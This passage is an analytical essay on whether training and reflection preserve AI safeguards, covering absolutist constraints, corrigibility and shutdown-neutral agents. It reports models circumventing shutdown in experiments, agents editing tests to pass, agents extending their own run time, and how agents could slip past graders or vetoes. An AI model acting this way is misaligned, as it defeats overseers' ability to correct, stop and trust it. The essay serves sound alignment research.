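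The researchers found the most reliable cycle by adjusting the doses of the three chemicals, much as purpose-trained opponents searched for weaknesses in Go programs. If worms rarely meet those doses together, selection has had little chance to remove the cycle. A fruit fly's choice of mate, by contrast, directly affects how many offspring it has. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that males ranked females from different inbred lines consistently and had more offspring as a result of their choices. Both results fit Bales's expectation that consistency will appear mainly where it matters.

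An animal's consistency can vary with how much a choice matters. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry, and describes cycles in one monkey's choices when she was full. She faced each pair of foods only a couple of times, so some of these cycles could be noise.

A disposition that gets an animal less food in the laboratory may also have been beneficial in the wild. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options with different chances of food. The birds preferred a lower chance if they learned straight after choosing whether food was coming, although they could do nothing with the information. A predator that learns early that its prey will escape can abandon the chase and save time. If the starlings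 could have used the information in this way, their preference would have maximised their gains.

Natural selection can even produce intransitive choices because they are the best ones available. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows how this can happen when the options an animal has now affect what it expects later. An option it doesn't choose now may still protect it against a run of bad luck. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes another way, which depends on how long each option takes to use.

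Suppose, for example, that food A provides 20 calories and takes 1 minute to eat, B provides 32 and takes 2 minutes, and C provides 45 and takes 3 minutes. Only two of the foods grow in any one area. In each minute when it isn't eating, an animal has a 50% chance of finding A, 10% of finding B and 50% of finding C, provided that food grows in the area. If it finds nothing, it looks again a minute later. The table shows the animal's average calories per minute under two rules for what to do when it finds both foods.

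| Foods in the area | If it takes the quicker food | If it takes the slower food | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11.05 | 11.09 | B |
| B and C | 11.73 | 11.76 | C |
| A and C | 14.17 | 13.75 | A |

The best-fed animal therefore picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Where A and C both grow, food turns up often, so a long meal takes time the animal could have used to find another. B is rare, so in areas with B the animal loses less by eating slowly, because it would have spent more of that time waiting.

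Someone who moved the animal from area to area, taking a little from it at each swap, could lead it round the circle. Nobody does this in the wild, and an animal with a fixed ranking would eat less in at least one of the three areas. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* cautions that repeated exposure to different conditions can change an animal's state, making its choices look irrational when they are not.

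Training could produce the same pattern in an AI agent. If developers reward an agent for the value of the jobs it finishes per hour, it should choose quick jobs when work is plentiful and longer ones when work is scarce. Its choices across different queues might form a cycle, which training would reinforce because it raised the score. But the agent could also learn the general rule behind these choices, which is to weigh each job against the other work it could do in that time. If it knew someone was about to move it to another queue, it could use that rule to refuse the swaps, whereas an animal with only the inherited habit could not.

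Selection need not favour maximizing expected utility under risk either. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* presents an evolutionary model in which the fittest organisms weight probabilities pessimistically instead of taking them at face value. These models show what selection can favour under their assumptions, but not how often it has done so.

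### Boards and elections

Bales takes his examples of well-optimised but exploitable institutions from business and politics. Three directors with consistent but different rankings can vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A model that switches between three rankings can appear to have a cycle for the same reason. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either a board's exploitability does little harm in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

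There is a good case that voting cycles on a board do little harm to the company. If three directors ranked three options at random, their votes would form a cycle only one time in 18, and directors who want the same company to succeed will probably agree more often than that. A cycle does let a chair who sets the agenda choose the outcome. If she puts two options to a vote and then the winner against the third, the third will win. But the company still ends up with a plan that one of its directors ranked first. It loses from switching between plans only if the board keeps reopening the question.

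Democracies reopen questions more often. Bales imagines one government that prefers X to Y, a second that prefers Y to Z, and a third that prefers Z to X. If each spends money undoing its predecessor's work, the country loses money without anyone exploiting it. Countries that keep holding elections despite such losses do so for other reasons, such as being able to remove a bad government. Democracy is therefore a poor example of a weakness that causes no loss, since the loss is real and people accept it for the sake of something else.

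Bales calls these considerations far from decisive, and selection among companies is imprecise anyway. If voting cycles cost a company 0.1% of its profits while luck changes them by 20% from year to year, its competitors are unlikely to drive it out for being inconsistent. Letting one person decide everything could prevent the cycles, but directors want a say and shareholders may distrust such a company. Some language models seem to switch between several rankings. A developer could train such a model towards one ranking without having to satisfy any directors, but would first have to notice the switching and think it worth fixing.

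## Whether act-based constraints and corrigibility survive

Developers may want an AI agent to keep a disposition even though it puts the agent at a disadvantage. One example is an act-based constraint, a rule that forbids or requires a kind of act however good or bad the results, such as a rule against killing. Another is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its developers correct, retrain or shut it down. If these safeguards are exploitable dispositions, whatever removes such dispositions from capable agents might remove the safeguards too.

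A rule against killing doesn't look exploitable at first. Suppose a stranger offers an agent £1 million to kill someone, and the agent refuses. It prefers forgoing the money to killing, so unlike the coffee drinker going round her cycle, it hasn't ended up worse off by its own standard.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training such rules into AI systems. If a system wants to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals have gone wrong than that it has correctly worked out that this would do the most good. A flat prohibition guards against that failure. In his model, an agent compares acts first by how far it expects them to violate its duties and considers their value only to break ties, so no amount of value can justify a greater expected violation.

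An agent that followed this model strictly could satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. It would violate only continuity, because no gain could make up for even a tiny added risk of killing, and nobody has an argument that violating continuity leads to a sure loss. So a strict constraint need not be an exploitable disposition. But the agent could do very little, since it could never even drive to the supermarket if staying at home carried a smaller risk of killing someone.

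Barrington therefore rounds the expected number of violations. If the agent rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing, a drive with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone counts as zero, and the agent decides whether to go based on value. He rounds the expected number of killings rather than the probability so that the number of people at risk still matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person is 0.001 expected killings, which rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a million people is 1,000 expected killings.

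### Ronnie's Revolver

Rounding makes the constraint usable, but it also makes the agent violate independence. Barrington shows this with Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is aiming a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and he knows exactly one chamber is loaded. If Chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, and not pulling it will let many other people (say, 1,000) die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

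| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | He kills Amber | Amber gets a fright | 0.01 |
| He doesn't pull it | 1,000 people die | Nothing happens | 10 |

Pulling the trigger carries 0.01 expected killings, which rounds to zero, so the choice depends on value and Ronnie should pull. But if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, he would be certain to kill Amber by pulling, and he would have a duty not to. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he should refrain if he knows whether Chamber 1 is loaded, whatever the answer, but pull if he doesn't know. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under that principle, if he should refrain given that an event happens and also given that it doesn't, he should refrain without knowing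 whether it happens.

Barrington finds the violation reasonable because Ronnie's uncertainty is large enough to remove the duty but small enough that a thousand lives are still at stake. No other state of knowledge meets both conditions.

Ronnie may also pay to avoid free information, a consequence of the case that Barrington doesn't discuss. Suppose a display is about to show which chamber is loaded. Once Ronnie has seen it, he won't pull the trigger, whatever it shows, so the expected number of deaths will rise from 0.01 to 10. If he values a life at £1 million, he would pay almost £10 million to have the display covered. An expected utility maximiser that could ignore the display would never pay to avoid it.

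The agent can incur this loss even if nobody exploits it. The display could be an ordinary safety sensor, and the agent could spend time or effort working around it. Developers would not want an agent to have a reason to switch off a sensor that could warn it that it was about to kill someone.

Barrington argues that money-pump arguments don't show such agents to be irrational. These arguments show that an agent brings about a worse outcome than it could have, but an agent with duties doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. If it gives up some value to keep a duty, it hasn't lost anything by its own standard.

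That deals with the stranger's £1 million, but less clearly with the display. Ronnie could leave the display uncovered and pull the trigger whatever it showed. The same people would live and die as if he had covered it, and he would keep his money. Before he looks, this plan carries a 1% risk of killing, which rounds to zero, so he prefers it to paying. He pays only because he knows he wouldn't go through with it. If his duty applies to each plan as a whole, he has followed a dominated strategy by his own standard. If it also rules out any plan that includes knowingly killing someone, the cheaper plan was never open to him and he has lost nothing.

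### A hundred small risks

Rounding can also lead an agent to do what its duty was supposed to prevent. Suppose it can perform 100 acts, each with an independent 1% chance of killing a different person. The expected killings from each act round to zero, so the agent may perform any of them for a small gain. If it performs all 100, the chance that it kills at least one person is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The expected number of killings is then one, and the agent would have refused a single act with that expectation.

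Barrington's reply about outcomes doesn't help here, because the agent fails by the standard of its own duties. Someone who wanted a person dead could split the killing into steps that the agent would accept one at a time. The agent might even find such steps on its own, since Barrington expects such a system to look for loopholes in its duties.

In a footnote, he proposes to fix this by making the rounding depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. A simple version would add past risks to the present one before rounding. If anything below 0.05 expected killings rounds to zero, the agent's duty permits four of the 100 acts and forbids the fifth.

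Limiting an agent's total risk requires a record of past risks, just as the traveller with incomplete preferences needs a record of the tickets she has turned down. If 100 copies of the agent each performed one act, they would need a shared record. An agent could also use up a lifetime limit through ordinary work. If it sent out 1,000 delivery vans a day, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a killing on each trip, it would reach a limit of 0.05 after 500 days and have to stop. Developers could let old risks expire, but then a patient exploiter could wait for them to expire before making the next request.

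### Rewarding the constraint

Even if the constraint is exploitable, training need not remove it. Barrington argues that coherence arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, and developers can choose a different one. He imagines a painkiller that would cure a patient's headache but has a 50% chance of killing her. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the agent for each cure and punish it severely for each death. Barrington would punish it every time it prescribed the drug, even when the patient recovered. An agent trained this way would not get more reward by dropping the constraint.

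He also suggests splitting the system into two parts. One part proposes acts that would earn the most reward, and the other vetoes any that carry too much risk of violating a duty. The proposing part earns nothing from vetoed acts, so it should learn to stop proposing them.

Both designs depend on recognising forbidden acts. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of reward when the developers' grading program misses such an act and loses 10 when the program catches it. If the misses are random, catching one act in eleven is enough to remove the average gain from breaking the rule, so a moderate rate of misses does little harm. Consistently missing the same kind of act is more dangerous. A program that judged each act separately would catch the painkiller and miss the hundred small risks every time. The agent could learn to obey the rule only where the program could detect violations.

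A veto has the same weakness, and the part that makes proposals in effect searches for it. If the veto misses one forbidden proposal in 10,000, and the proposing part tries a million of them, about 100 will get through. Each of those 100 earns reward, which makes similar proposals more likely.

Barrington's argument also covers only the training he describes. If developers train the constraint in and later train the same agent for performance alone, with no penalty for forbidden acts, the agent could gain by dropping the constraint. A separate veto would be more likely to survive, because developers could leave it unchanged while they trained the rest of the system, though the search for the veto's mistakes would continue.

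### Two pressures on a constraint

There can therefore be pressure to remove a constraint for two reasons. If the constraint makes the agent exploitable, the agent loses out only when it receives the losing series of offers. If the constraint stops the agent from doing something that earns reward, the agent loses out every time it would otherwise have broken the constraint.

A coding agent might have a rule against editing the tests that check its work. On some difficult tasks, it could pass only by editing them. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the pressures can differ.

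| What happens in training | How often | Expected gain per episode from dropping the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| A money pump costs the agent 1 unit of reward | Once in a million episodes | 0.000001 |
| The rule costs the agent 1 unit by stopping it from editing a test | Once in 100 episodes | 0.01 |
| The rule saves the agent from a penalty of 10 for editing a test | Once in 100 episodes | −0.1 |

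Without a penalty for breaking the rule, the pressure against it is 10,000 times the pressure from the money pump. Training supports the rule if the penalty is reliable. What an agent gives up by obeying a rule therefore threatens constraints more than money pumps do, unless money pumps are common or cause enormous losses.

This threat doesn't depend on incoherence. An expected utility maximiser could satisfy every axiom while assigning a huge but finite disutility to editing tests. It would still lose reward whenever that disutility held it back, so training for performance alone would tend to reduce the disutility. So even if Bales is right that unexploited weaknesses can survive, developers can't conclude that constraints will.

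Like any firm disposition, a firm constraint would weaken slowly at first. Under the logistic curve used earlier, an agent that edits a test on 0.1% of the occasions when editing would help changes about 1/250 as fast as one that edits half the time. But each rewarded edit makes another more likely, so the change speeds up.

A rule faces no such pressure if following it never lowers the agent's score in training. A coding agent seldom has a chance to raise its score by killing someone, so training for performance is unlikely to remove a rule against killing. Training also does little to maintain the rule, which could drift or fail to apply in an unfamiliar setting. Such training is most likely to remove everyday rules.

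Reflection could also threaten a constraint. Barrington's agent wants value that its duties stop it from getting, and it could get more by removing those duties. Whether the duties permit this depends on how the developers specified them. If the duty not to kill counts killings the agent would later commit, it forbids an edit that would make them likely. If the duty covers only the act the agent is performing now, it permits both editing the duty out and building a successor without it, since neither act itself kills anyone.

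### Why a goal-directed agent might resist shutdown

Corrigibility faces the same pressure. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

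Yudkowsky, a co-author of that paper, and others think that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. An agent can do little to achieve most goals once someone has turned it off. It can recognize this without valuing its own survival, because the reasoning it uses to plan a task also lets it work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. As it gets better at finding ways around obstacles, it becomes more likely to find a way to avoid shutdown.

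This argument doesn't depend on a money pump, because a corrigible agent achieves less of its goal whenever it lets somebody interrupt useful work, whether or not its preferences are coherent. Showing that unexploited incoherence is harmless therefore doesn't refute the argument.

Several mathematical results support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left or the right, each of which offers further choices, or shut down permanently. For most goals the agent might have, something in one of the rooms is better than shutdown, so agents that care about the distant future tend to avoid shutting down.

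*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, applies similar reasoning to agents that meet a new situation after training. If an agent could keep returning to any of n states other than shutdown, then n/(n+1) of the goals that fit everything it did in training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

Thorstad objects that this result applies to real agents only if training is equally likely to produce any of those goals. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake can still work out that she shouldn't steal it. An AI system that has learned not to steal other snakes probably won't steal an albino one either. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in training might also honour them outside training.

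The earlier disagreement about generalisation also applies to corrigibility. If consistency spreads from trained choices to untested ones, obedience to shutdown requests might spread too. But training can also teach an agent to overcome interruptions to finish its work, and that lesson could spread just as easily.

Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cared about people's wishes could likewise comply with a shutdown request, and could take an urgent one as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every capable agent will resist. But the argument assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes, and developers want corrigibility partly as protection in case the agent doesn't.

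The experiments that Thorstad discusses don't settle the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. The models seem to have put the assigned task first until told clearly that shutdown took priority. These models are now more than a year old.

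Barrington proposes to make an agent corrigible by giving it duties. Earlier proposals tried to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button, which he considers nearly impossible to get exactly right. His agent would prefer that nobody pressed the button, but would have a duty not to interfere and another to comply if somebody did. Developers would have to word these duties carefully, because an agent that had to comply only once it knew about the press might have a reason not to find out, as Ronnie has a reason to cover the display.

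### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. In his terms, a trajectory is everything that happens in a run until someone shuts the agent down. He wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent might prefer making three paperclips in two steps to making two paperclips in two steps, but have no preference between either of these and making one paperclip in one step. These missing preferences are gaps, like the traveller's gap between the sea and the mountains.

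Theorems that predict resistance to shutdown generally assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent, whose preferences are incomplete. A policy such as Petersen's could keep the gaps in its preferences from exposing it to a sure loss.

An agent with no preference between a long run and a short one might be expected to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that in practice an agent never chooses a length outright. Whatever it does, it might run for a long time or a short time, and resisting only changes the odds. He gives an example in which an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

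| | Run lasts one step | Run lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance; makes 1 | 10% chance; makes 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance; makes 0 | 90% chance; makes 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, but only because resisting makes a long run more likely. Whether the run is short or long, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting. Thornley's agent has no preference for long runs, so it allows shutdown. He calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one run length to another.

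Thornley derives neutrality from the gaps by adding the principle that an agent won't spend resources to change the odds between options when it has no preference between them. For example, someone with no preference between five flavours of ice cream won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel that picks her flavour. He thinks training will teach agents this principle, because an agent that bribes a barista to hand it one of two identical cups of coffee wastes its user's money, and training will discourage that.

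The coffee example doesn't carry over easily to shutdown. The user doesn't care which cup the agent brings, but may well care how long the agent works. If the bribe led to an extra hour of useful work, a reward based on results could encourage the bribe. So ordinary training may teach the agent to follow the principle when choosing cups of coffee, but to do the opposite when its choices affect how long it runs.

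Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent adds up the value it would get at each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can either take $1 in the first step and get nothing in the second, or invest, getting nothing in the first step and $3 in the second. Taking the $1 is worth $1 whether the run lasts one step or two, for a total of $2. Investing is worth nothing in a one-step run and $3 in a two-step run, for a total of $3, so the agent invests.

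Thornley's argument that an agent won't resist shutdown requires resisting to set back the agent's goals at least slightly. He thinks it nearly always will, because it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue those goals. An agent might also prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

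The case is harder if surviving an attempt at resistance is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the agent in the table expects to make ten paperclips in a long run after resisting, because getting that far would show it is powerful. The totals are then 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so it would resist under the adding rule. Thornley expects it to make only a feeble attempt, since surviving after a feeble attempt is even stronger evidence of power. In his example, this raises its chance of a long run from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring only if an attempt that takes little effort is always unlikely to succeed, but an agent with access to the right computer might be able to block shutdown with a single command.

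### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents on a reward designed to produce these preferences. The agents collected coins in a gridworld, a small grid of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and to gridworlds that the agents hadn't seen in training. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. In one example, the agent could reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and reach a coin worth 4.

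An agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, it receives this reward for a coin of value c:

r(c) = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs. The power of λ discourages repetition. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In round 3, choosing the long run again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

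Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between run lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 79–21 split scores about 0.75, and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. On the 200 test grids, the average scores were:

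| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, PPO | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary reward, A2C | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| New reward, PPO | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| New reward, A2C | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents trained on the new reward were also more useful on this measure. Cullen and colleagues suspect choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A small fine-tuned language model was also given 100 prompts in which it could increase its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on ordinary reward. This is a large drop, but 47% is also close to the 50% expected if the model chose at random.

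*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the work, describes a better test on two larger models. In training, the models chose only between definite short and long runs. The new test offered them a trade that made a long run more likely and raised their expected score, but lowered the score they would get at either length. A neutral model should never accept this trade.

| | Qwen3-8B, before and after training | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training |
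|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run when offered a definite choice | 99.5%, then 48.7% | 78.9%, then 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0%, then 29.7% | 41.8%, then 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4%, then 0.6% | 53.0%, then 0.0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so coin-tossing can't explain this result. The training generalized to a kind of choice that it never included. But a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases. It would be close to neutral only if it always gave its most likely answer.

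The models may also have learned different dispositions. When influencing shutdown would improve the score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. Llama still tended to avoid it, so it may have acquired a general aversion to influencing shutdown. Such an aversion could still be useful, but Thornley's argument doesn't explain how far it would extend.

### Whether neutrality would last

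Neutrality is easier to grade in training than Barrington's duties, because a program can easily measure how long a run lasted but may fail to recognise some acts that risk killing someone. Thornley has suggested that this makes neutrality easier to train reliably, and that its simplicity may help it to generalise.

The difficulty is that neutrality reduces reward. In the example grid, an agent that always presses the button collects a reward of 4, while a neutral agent collects 2 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 3. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad points out that developers could make the loss as large as they liked by placing more coins within reach of a longer run.

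He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the two situations. The taxpayer would rather stay out of jail, but the neutral agent has no preference for a longer run, so it hasn't lost anything by its own standard. The developers have lost coins, however, and they decide how to train it next.

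Further training on ordinary reward, in grids like these, would reward a neutral agent for pressing the button. The agents trained only on ordinary reward scored zero for neutrality, which suggests that such training would make a neutral agent less neutral. None of the reported experiments tried this on an agent that was already neutral, so nobody knows how quickly its neutrality would disappear.

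Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the special reward in every later stage of training, or by leaving out tasks in which the agent can affect how long it runs. Without such tasks, training would give the agent no direct reason to prefer longer runs, just as training without money pumps gives it no direct reason to lose cyclic preferences. But many useful tasks give the agent some influence over how long it runs. A coding agent might finish more work by extending its own time limit, and a reward for finished work would then favour extending it.

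Reflection seems less of a threat. GPT-4 wrote that it would remove the cycles in its preferences, but a neutral agent's preferences have gaps rather than cycles, and it can avoid a sure loss without filling them. A neutral agent also won't rewrite itself to value longer runs, because the rewrite would use resources and otherwise mainly change how long the agent was likely to run.

A neutral agent might still accept a change that made it more productive at every length but less neutral as a side effect. It might also build or employ less neutral agents for the same reason. In a reply below *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that neutrality offers no guarantee if creating other agents looks worthwhile at each length. He expects the new agents to be exact copies, and therefore neutral, because altering a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities would probably require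 a training process that developers could notice. But an agent could also hand part of its work to another company's existing model, which nobody had trained to be neutral.
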